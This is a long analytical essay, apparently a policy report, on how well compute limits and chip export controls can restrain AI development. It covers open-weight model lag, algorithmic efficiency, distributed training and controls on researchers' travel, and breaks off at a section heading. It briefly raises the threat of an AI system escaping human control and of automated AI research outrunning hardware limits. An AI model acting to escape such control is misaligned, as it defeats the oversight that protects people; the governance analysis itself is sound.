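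Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with an index that combines many tests. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The lag grows each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. By then, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 368. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Moonshot had offered the model online since 23 October, so customers could use it when it was 52 days behind.

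Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI uses its own general capability index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, estimates the lag in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also estimates it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photos. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are secret.

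| Test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General index, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
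| Secret benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

Timing explains some of the difference between a lag of three months and one of six or seven. The cybersecurity estimate came out on 16 October, a week before K3.1 Pro, and uses GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, so a newer estimate might show a shorter lag. But companies find it easier to prepare for well-known tests than for unfamiliar ones, which would explain the longer lags on secret benchmarks. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, the researcher Nathan Lambert writes that open-model developers are very good at keeping pace on established benchmarks, but that closed models are more robust at similar scores. The lag for new kinds of work is therefore probably longer than three months.

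A fixed set of tests can also hide progress by the best models. In SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, DeepSeek V3 almost matched GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 to 95.5 on tests suited to models of that period. But by then OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model, which was better at problems those tests barely covered.

All these figures omit models that companies keep to themselves. If American companies hold back stronger models than Chinese companies do, the true gap is larger.

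The lag is not necessarily the result of the chip controls, because a company with plenty of chips can also fall behind. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI compute and faces no chip controls at home, yet its open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind the frontier and scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### What Chinese developers say

Several leading Chinese developers have said they need more chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the problem for his company was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In a December 2025 technical report, DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

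Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, described a different disadvantage at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. He said OpenAI could devote a great deal of compute to research on its next generation of models, while his team used most of its compute to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that month that Chinese technology leaders were tempering expectations.

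Developers have reasons to exaggerate chip shortages. They can blame a shortage for a disappointing model, and complaining about American controls may bring government support. But Lin's account is plausible because it fits how companies use compute. The final training run is a small part of research spending, so a company that is short of chips can still finish one good model by running fewer experiments, but it then has fewer new ideas for the next one.

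In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, a Moonshot representative attributes Kimi K3's improvement to a new architecture and denies that it came from copying existing models. 佘 still lists compute and funding as disadvantages for Chinese developers. From late July to late October 2026, they released only smaller, cheaper models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released several flagships. A chip shortage could explain this pause, but so could Anthropic's stronger defences against distillation, which began around the same time. However, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro despite those defences.

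### How a large compute gap can produce a small lag

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but rates the G7 group as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. Lambert was surprised that American developers' advantage in compute had not widened their lead over open models.

A simple calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose that the leader and the follower both increase their compute 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, and that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result fourfold a year. The fourfold figure is only an assumption for illustration. The follower can then match a training run ten times as demanding each year (2.5 × 4), so

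lag in years = log₁₀(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months |
| 7 times (United States and China since 2022) | 10 months |
| 25 times (Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026) | 17 months |

A sevenfold difference in compute thus produces a lag of less than a year, because the frontier moves so quickly that even a much weaker developer soon reaches its earlier level. This is close to the 8–10 month lag on secret benchmarks, but the match may be a coincidence because the rate of progress used here is invented.

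The three-month lag on Raschka's index would imply an advantage of less than twofold. The lag may be so short partly because national compute totals are a poor guide to the compute used in individual training runs. American compute is divided among several leading developers and hundreds of millions of users, whereas a Chinese developer can concentrate its chips on one model. It can also avoid approaches that have failed for others, and may learn from a stronger model's outputs.

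A compute shortage may limit how many people a company can serve more than it limits the quality of its best model. If Moonshot had a tenth of OpenAI's compute, it could still release a model of similar quality, but it could run far fewer copies. Lambert's original Interconnects post, *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, treats the long-run contest between open and closed models as more about economics than ability. Fewer customers bring in less revenue, which leaves less money for the next model, so the harm from a shortage can build up for years before it appears in benchmark results.

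### Which explanation fits best?

China's falling share of compute, the smuggling, the developers' complaints and DeepSeek's return to Nvidia are all consistent with the view that controls have slowed China. On published tests, China's lag is mostly between three and ten months, and some of it would probably exist without controls because China has less revenue and started later. The controls therefore seem to have delayed China's best models by months at most, but their effect on how much AI China can run could be much larger.

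The controls may also have had too many gaps or come too late to show their full effect. Chinese developers could buy the H800 until Washington restricted it in October 2023, and DeepSeek later trained V3 on these chips. They could also rent chips abroad with little restriction until November 2026, and Huawei could use stockpiled foreign memory to keep Ascend production going for about two years after the ban. If this explanation is right, Chinese developers should fall further behind in 2027 and 2028, with the memory stockpile running out and rentals restricted. If the lag stays at a few months even as China's share of compute keeps falling, compute matters less for catching up than supporters of the controls believe.

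Others credit more efficient methods. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* connects chip restrictions with the growing use of open models that need less compute. A chip shortage gives engineers a strong reason to save compute, and Moonshot's account of Kimi K3 supports this view. But American developers can also adopt published methods and use them on more chips, so an efficient method may offset a shortage for a while without removing the disadvantage. Efficiency gains also don't show that the controls had no effect, since the same engineers might have built something better with more chips.

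The most likely account combines these explanations. The controls substantially reduced China's compute, but leaks and stockpiles delayed the shortage, and good engineering kept much of it from showing in the best models. The trend in the lag offers little evidence that the controls are increasingly holding Chinese models back. In cybersecurity, AISI found that open models went from 6–10 months behind the frontier through most of 2025 to 4–7 months behind. If the controls were having a growing effect, the lag should have increased, unless something else was helping Chinese models catch up faster.

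### A smaller state without China's industry

Chip controls would leave a smaller state with fewer alternatives than China has. ChinaTalk estimates that about a third of the compute available to China comes from chips made there. A country with no equivalent of Huawei, SMIC or China's memory makers would lack that source and would probably take decades to build one. It would also have less power to retaliate. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in critical raw materials, which gives other governments a reason to limit the pressure they put on it.

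On the other hand, the state might need very few chips. A project with 10,000 H100-equivalents would use only 1.5% of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025. Leakage too small to make much difference to the balance between the United States and China could therefore supply the whole project. Training a frontier model from scratch would still take years on that many chips, but the project could start from Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download. A bloc that cut off the chips would limit how much the project could improve the model and how many copies it could run, but could not stop the project from getting within three months of the frontier.

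Such a state is less able to rely on efficient methods to make up for a lack of chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot have hundreds of capable engineers and can recruit more from a large domestic industry. A new project could copy their published methods, but it might struggle to solve the problems that appear when thousands of chips have to work together.

China could also supply chips to states that a bloc without China was trying to cut off. The bloc might not notice this problem at first, because Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can make, which leaves few for export. If Chinese memory production grows as planned, Huawei could have enough to export by 2030.

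## Will limits on compute keep working as training becomes more efficient?

A training compute threshold is a fixed number, but the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better data. If a capability needs C FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs

C ÷ g^t

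Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table applies that range to a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP. The third column uses the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for 16 H100s, the largest cluster their draft agreement would leave unmonitored. The last column gives the time until the requirement falls to the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Yearly factor g | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Years until a 10^24 limit allows it |
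|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 7.4 years | 4.2 |
| 10 | 10^23 | 73 days | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.25 × 10^22 | 9 days | 1.5 |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 8 hours | 1.1 |

At the low rate, the limit works for about four years, but at the high rate, within three years a hidden cluster could finish the run overnight. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar also improves about 1.3-fold a year, so a hidden project would need fewer chips over time and could buy more of them with the same budget.

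### Why the estimates differ so much

The two ends of Barnett's range measure different things. The low figure, 3, comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The high figure, 60, comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from later phases of training and from learning from stronger models.

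Scher took a series of scores on a general index and tracked how the least compute needed to reach each one fell over time. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and an average using his own weights was 57-fold. Results for single scores ran from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. The highest comes from comparing xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level about a week later with far less. Training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. After a critic objected to including Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Scher removed both. The average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median looks more reliable. His overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

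Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed fell that fast every month, it would fall about 244-million-fold (5^12) in a year. Such absurd results are possible because few developers publish their training compute, so a trend may depend on two or three models.

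More elaborate statistics don't remove the uncertainty about how fast training is becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that one common model falsely assumes every developer has equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculated that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency grows 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold.

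The catch-up rate that Scher measured matters most to a bloc, because an excluded project would mostly be copying what others had already done. But some of that speed depends on having a stronger model to copy. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it doesn't by itself take a model past its teacher. If a halt stopped anyone from training better teachers, the highest catch-up rates would probably apply only up to today's frontier.

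### Do the gains reach small projects?

Earlier work had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested where these gains came from by removing modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measuring how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together by less than a factor of 10.

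They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as training compute increased. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold from all the improvements they considered. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain might be only 20-fold. They conclude that developers with more compute benefit more from new algorithms. They also conclude that limits on compute could slow the discovery of new algorithms, because a method that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test.

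This is good news for a bloc, but there are two reasons to be cautious. First, Epoch AI points out that the experiments stop at about 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusion depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Second, a project that is small by today's standards could still use far more compute than the 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues used. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, nearly 40 times that budget. A hidden project of that size would get most of the gains already found, though it might miss future ones that need a frontier-sized run.

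Better data probably spreads more easily. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. The newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together they improved efficiency about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. That is far below the other estimates, partly because Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP. They suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because large models have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) also credits data with most of the improvement, but thinks new algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

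Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, illustrates what a modest cluster can now do. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that a new design, which uses only part of the model for each token, should have made training 6.7 times more efficient at 10^23 FLOP, but the gain on the project's chips was 3.6-fold. In August 2026, Marin started training a model with 535 billion parameters. A Chinese news report, Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), says the run is planned to use 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP over about three months on 11 Nvidia systems with 792 chips in total. The draft agreement would forbid this run. But Marin publishes its code, data recipe and failed experiments as it goes, so a team anywhere can learn from them.

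### Joining many small clusters

Distributed training could undermine the limit on cluster size. In the simplest version, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains on different data. At every step, each site computes a gradient, a list of proposed changes to all the model's weights. The sites average their gradients and all apply the result, so their copies stay identical.

But the list has as many entries as the model has parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long each exchange would take for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. One exchange would take about eight days, and the 235,000 exchanges in a full training run would take 5,000 years.

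A method called DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges rarer. As *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes it, each site trains alone for H steps and then shares only the total change, which cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of H. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, set H to 30 and also made each message much smaller. From every block of 4,096 numbers, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Compared with sending every number in 32 bits, the saving is

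(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Each site stored the information it left out of each message and added it to later ones, so most of it arrived late instead of being lost. Together, the two reductions cut traffic about 4,400-fold. The chips computed for 20 minutes, then waited 70 seconds for the exchange, so they were busy 94.5% of the time.

The table compares this run with two earlier training runs over the internet and with a conventional model from Meta. The FLOP figures use the rule of six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

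| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
| Consilience (2025) | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B (2023) | Conventional cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 |

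Covenant-72B roughly matched a good open model from 2023 with a little over half that model's compute, and about a thousandth of Grok 4's. The newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) calls it a model users would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 but might find old-fashioned now.

Each participant in that run needed eight B200 chips, because every site had to hold the whole model. That is about 18 H100-equivalents, just over the limit in the draft agreement. Barnett mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters as one possible defence, and this would work well against this method. But *Orion-100B*, Macrocosmos' account of its own later run, presents the memory requirement as a flaw to be fixed. According to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, that run split a 100-billion-parameter model across 48 single A100 chips in five American data centres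 and reached about 65% of the speed of a centralised run.

TAO Daily calls Orion-100B the largest decentralised run ever announced, but that could be true only of its parameter count. Forty-eight A100s running at full theoretical speed would need about a year to match Covenant-72B's total compute. 0G, which sells decentralised computing, cites a larger 107-billion-parameter system from June 2025, but that run tested a training framework and did not produce a finished model.

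The later phase of training, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores, is easier to distribute because most of the work is generating answers. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines connected over the internet to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way. As developers devote more of their compute to this phase, the distance between machines will matter less.

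Slow connections between sites still make training less efficient. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports tests of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at eight sites with 100-megabit connections. When the sites exchanged updates every 100 steps, their chips were busy only 36% of the time. Exchanging every 1,000 steps raised this to 85%, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 28.2. Adding sites also lowers efficiency. Epoch AI reports that training at eight sites takes 1.5 times as much compute as training at one to get the same result, and estimates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much.

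On these figures, a cheat would need 200 permitted clusters of 16 H100s to train a 10^26 FLOP model in a year, if splitting the work between them lost no efficiency. If every eightfold increase in sites multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, the cheat would need about 720 clusters, or 11,500 chips. Buying and hiding that many would be difficult. But if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the same capability would need only about 12 clusters after three years, and if it grows tenfold each year, a single cluster could manage it in 73 days. Algorithmic progress is therefore a bigger threat to the limits than distributed training, which mainly makes the problem arrive sooner.

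Epoch AI expects decentralised projects to remain behind the frontier this decade, mostly because they will struggle to gather enough chips. The largest decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but from a tiny base. Decentralised training will keep improving because it also has legitimate uses. Large companies want to spread a run over several sites when no single site has enough electricity, and Google's researchers continue to publish on the technique, most recently in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026).

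### What a training limit doesn't count

A reasoning model works through a problem before answering, and it usually does better the longer it works. A limit on training compute does not count the compute the model uses for this, because it is used after training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. A developer just below the limit could therefore build a model that handles hard problems as well as one trained with compute well above it.

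How much this matters depends on the task. Barnett notes that if running a model to get dangerous results takes a very large amount of compute, only big clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those. But Scher points to research in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each in running costs, so the expense would deter almost nobody.

Existing models are a larger gap, because a limit on new training doesn't count the compute already used to train any open weights a project starts from. Epoch AI lists estimates that a single improvement made after pre-training often helps a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Distillation also leaves compute uncounted, because the usual accounting includes the training of the student model but not the teacher model.

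The draft agreement partly covers this by capping further training of older models at 10^23 FLOP. That is still about a fifth of the compute used in the whole Covenant-72B run, which is generous for adapting a model that is already strong. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) notes more generally that inspectors could prove a model used fewer than a set number of operations without anyone knowing whether the limit addresses the actual danger.

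### Which losses are permanent?

Barnett's main argument is that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He sorts the ways this could happen by how hard they would be to undo:

| Difficulty of reversing | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Algorithmic progress, new ways of building AI, training or releasing a dangerous model |
| Difficult | Widely scattered chips, advances in distributed training, society's dependence on AI |
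| Reversible | States refusing inspections, weak enforcement, lobbying by AI companies |

The items in the top row are mostly information. A government can seize hidden chips if it finds them, but it can't make thousands of engineers forget a better training method. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the point of no return is, because we can't predict how much compute a dangerous model will need. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now and keep chipmaking concentrated, even if they never impose a halt.

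A bloc can lower its limits as training methods improve, but this soon becomes impractical. If training became ten times more efficient in a year, the bloc would have to cut its cluster limit from 16 H100s to fewer than two to keep the same protection. Inspectors would then have to look for individual machines in universities and small companies, most of them used for harmless work. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a dangerous model.

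He is persuasive about the direction, but the speed is less certain. All the estimates of g come from years when developers were rapidly increasing their spending on compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that many gains depend on scale, a halt would slow algorithmic progress, and the top row of the table would fill more slowly than recent history suggests. A bloc might also restrict research on efficiency.

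Automated research could cancel this advantage. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which each generation of AI systems improves the software of the next. If that can happen without additional chips, hardware limits would no longer hold AI back. Epoch AI doubts this will happen because a shortage of compute would probably slow the research, but it still gives a roughly 15% chance to an extreme version with a 100,000-fold gain in one year. A bloc that relies on compute limits would have to finish its work before such systems exist, or keep them off unmonitored chips.

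### Leaders become more efficient too

A natural reply to Barnett is that better methods help everyone, so a company with 500 times as much compute as an excluded project keeps its 500-fold advantage. In fact, the gap would widen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Suppose a leader starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's run, and grows at that rate while controls hold an outsider at 10^24. After three years, the leader's advantage would be 62,500-fold, whatever the value of g. If larger runs also benefit more from new methods, the advantage would be even greater.

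This is a good argument if the danger lies in a rival overtaking the leaders, which is the main worry behind American export controls. It is much weaker if the danger lies in what a model can do. The outsider's fixed budget buys more each year:

| Yearly factor g | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after three years, in today's terms | Years until it matches Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 5.7 |
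| 10 | 10^27 | 2.7 |
| 60 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.5 |

At Epoch AI's central rate, the outsider is far behind after three years but has a model better than Grok 4. If a model that strong could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it would be dangerous even if a much stronger model existed elsewhere.

The leaders' advantage can still help if they use it for defence. They would reach each dangerous capability first, and at the central rate they would have nearly three years to fix vulnerable software or improve screening for dangerous DNA orders before the outsider caught up. That may be enough time to defend against cyberattacks, where a patch can remove the weakness. The lead would do little against an AI system that could escape human control, because the leaders would face that danger first.

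The reply also assumes that the leaders keep scaling up their training. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, the leaders would have the same 10^24 FLOP limit as everyone else, so an outsider that kept improving its methods would gain on them every year. A bloc that halts its own training therefore can't count on staying ahead, so it has to stop the outsider or limit how long the halt lasts.

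## Can governments control where AI researchers work?

An outsider with few chips depends heavily on people who can find better methods, and a bloc that halted its own frontier work would put many such people out of a job. A government can forbid its citizens to help foreign projects, stop them from leaving, refuse entry to foreigners who want to come and learn, or offer researchers more than a rival does. These measures reach different people, who have different ways around them:

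| Measure | Whom it reaches | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidding help to foreign projects | Citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live | Giving up citizenship or residence |
| Forbidding departure | People still in the country | Leaving before the ban, or staying abroad after a trip |
| Refusing entry | Foreigners who want to come | Studying or working somewhere else |
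| Outbidding rivals | Anyone willing to move for money or better conditions | Accepting a higher offer |

### The US-persons rule

The American controls of October 2022 covered people as well as chips. According to the law firm K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022), from 12 October a "US person" needed a licence to send certain items to an advanced Chinese chip plant, help someone else send them, or service them there, if the person knew the plant would use them to develop or make chips. This applied even to items outside American export law, such as a foreign machine with no American parts. "US person" includes citizens and green-card holders, so the rule applied to them even when they worked in China.

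The rule's text did not mention employment, but Cao pointed out in the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP that the ban on supporting chip production could cover it. Companies acted before this was clear. SCMP cited reports that the toolmaker Naura and the memory maker YMTC had stood down American workers, and Mezha.Media also listed ASML as having suspended American staff. Gordon (2022) wrote in *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms* that the rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives.

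Public filings show what happened at one company, Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), which makes machines for etching circuits. Gerald Yin, a naturalised American, founded it in 2004. AMEC said at first its business was operating as normal. Two naturalised Americans then left its board. SCMP reported that one of them, Du Zhiyou, stayed on as deputy general manager and a core technical employee, while the other gave up all his positions. zhangxinyue (2025), on the Chinese business site TMTPost, reports that three more American citizens stepped back from core technical roles in August 2023. Two others, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, also lost their status as "core technical personnel", reducing that group from nine to seven, but Shen noted that both remained employees.

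Yin himself changed his nationality. AMEC's 2022 annual report listed him as American, the next one omitted his nationality, and the 2024 report listed him as Chinese. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) describes a January 2026 filing showing that Yin, then 82, planned to sell a small part of his stake to pay taxes connected with the change.

The rule therefore worked within days on people who valued their American status more than their job, but not on the founder, who had the most invested in the company. How much it hurt AMEC is unclear, because an engineer who gives up a title but stays at the company can still answer colleagues' questions. AMEC's revenue rose from about 4.7 billion yuan in 2022 to about 9.1 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports, though Chinese chip plants also had fewer foreign tools to choose from by then.

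The rule covers chipmaking, not research on AI models. A bloc could write a similar one for AI, requiring its citizens to get a licence before working on any foreign training run above a set number of FLOP. This might be easier to apply than the original, because an engineer on a training team usually knows how large the run is, while someone servicing a chipmaking machine may not know which chips it will make. But it would give the bloc no authority over the outsider's own citizens, who would probably make up most of the team.

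### China's travel approvals

China has gone further by controlling whether AI staff can travel abroad. Earlier restrictions mostly applied to executives of state-owned companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics, according to the Taiwanese news report *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). In 2026 the government extended them to private AI companies. *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, 26 May 2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad.

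Enforcement of China's AI travel curbs seems partly informal. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes employers asking senior researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek.

In September China extended the restrictions to families. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report of 28 September, says that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. Officials had recently begun telling startup founders and heads of important companies about the change. According to the report, this is not an outright ban and may not apply to the families of everyone on the list, but Beijing plans to add more people over time. The extension closes an obvious gap, because an executive who gets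 permission to attend a conference is much more likely to come back if their family is still in China.

All of this comes from anonymous sources, and nobody has published the list, so the measure is hard to evaluate from outside. Chinese engineers may find it almost as hard to know whether their next promotion will require them to give up their passports.

### The exit rules of September 2026

China's cabinet, the State Council, adopted a regulation on entry and exit that took effect on 15 September. *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (Mok, 2026) dates the regulation to 22 July, and the official news agency released the text on 31 July. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) includes the Chinese text and a translation.

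Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments may bar a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the person has broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security". Bans on other grounds, such as crimes committed abroad, last from six months to three years. The article sets no maximum for technology cases, so those bans could apparently last indefinitely.

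Article 6 requires officials to tell the person in writing why they have imposed the ban and how to challenge it. But they may withhold this notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so some people may learn of a ban only at the airport. Officers can also ask travellers for documents and electronic data when checking the purpose of a trip.

Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, writes that the restrictions specifically target people working in batteries, rare earths and AI. But Article 4 names no industry and requires a breach of some other rule, whereas the travel approvals can apply to researchers who have done nothing wrong, because of what they know. The two could still overlap in practice if a department decides that explaining a training method to a foreign employer is an unlicensed export of technology,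 since taking a job abroad could then itself be the breach.

*《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), an analysis by the Japanese trade-security organisation CISTEC, concludes that Article 4 of China's exit and entry rules gives exit bans on security grounds a clear legal basis. Chinese officials had already used such a ban in March, during their review of Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus.

### The undoing of the Manus deal

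Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for users. It started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it became a Singapore company, laid off staff in China and removed its Chinese online presence, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Prior says it moved partly to avoid American limits on investment and to reach global markets. Meta bought it on 29 December for a reported $2 billion, about four times the earlier $500 million valuation reported in China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

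China's commerce ministry said in January that it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus under the rules on export control, technology trade and outbound investment. In March the authorities reportedly barred Manus's co-founders from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission said the purchase was prohibited under China's foreign-investment security review and ordered the parties to undo it (China Daily, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*, 2026). In June, Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus. In August Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had created since the purchase, and by September the founders were running it as an independent company again.

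China thus undid an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. It claimed authority over the deal because the technology and the people came from China, much as the United States claims authority over chips made anywhere with American tools. But the claim alone might not have been enough. The founders were in China when the authorities stopped them from leaving, and Beijing would have had much less to threaten them with if they had stayed in Singapore. Chinese founders who plan to sell to an American company now have a strong reason to move their whole families abroad first.

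The order also could not take back whatever Meta's staff had already learned from Manus. Meta had owned the company for nearly four months before the order and kept some operational links until about June, which gave engineers plenty of time to talk to each other. Beijing did recover the company and keep the founders available for future work.

InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report, says the purchase of Manus increased officials' fears of losing technology and talent. 黃 cautions that there is no evidence that the case directly caused the new family restrictions.

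### Where leading researchers train and work

How many people a government can reach depends on where they are. The think tank MacroPolo, in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, counted researchers whose papers the NeurIPS conference had accepted, which it treated as roughly the top fifth of the field:

| Share of leading AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
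| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

In 2022, institutions in the United States and China employed 70% of these researchers. A bloc that included both countries could regulate most of them through domestic employers. A bloc without China would have no authority over the 28% employed there, and would need immigration law or good salaries to keep many of the Chinese graduates who worked in its laboratories.

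These figures are old for a fast-moving field. They are also an imperfect measure of the people who matter most here, because the leading companies publish little of their best work and writing a good conference paper takes different skills from keeping thousands of chips working together. MacroPolo found that the top 2% or so of researchers were more concentrated, with 57% working in the United States and 12% in China.

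China's rising share seems to come more from people who trained in China and stayed than from researchers returning home. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, found that more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China. An American ban on helping foreign projects would have applied to hardly anyone at DeepSeek.

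### Visas and investigations

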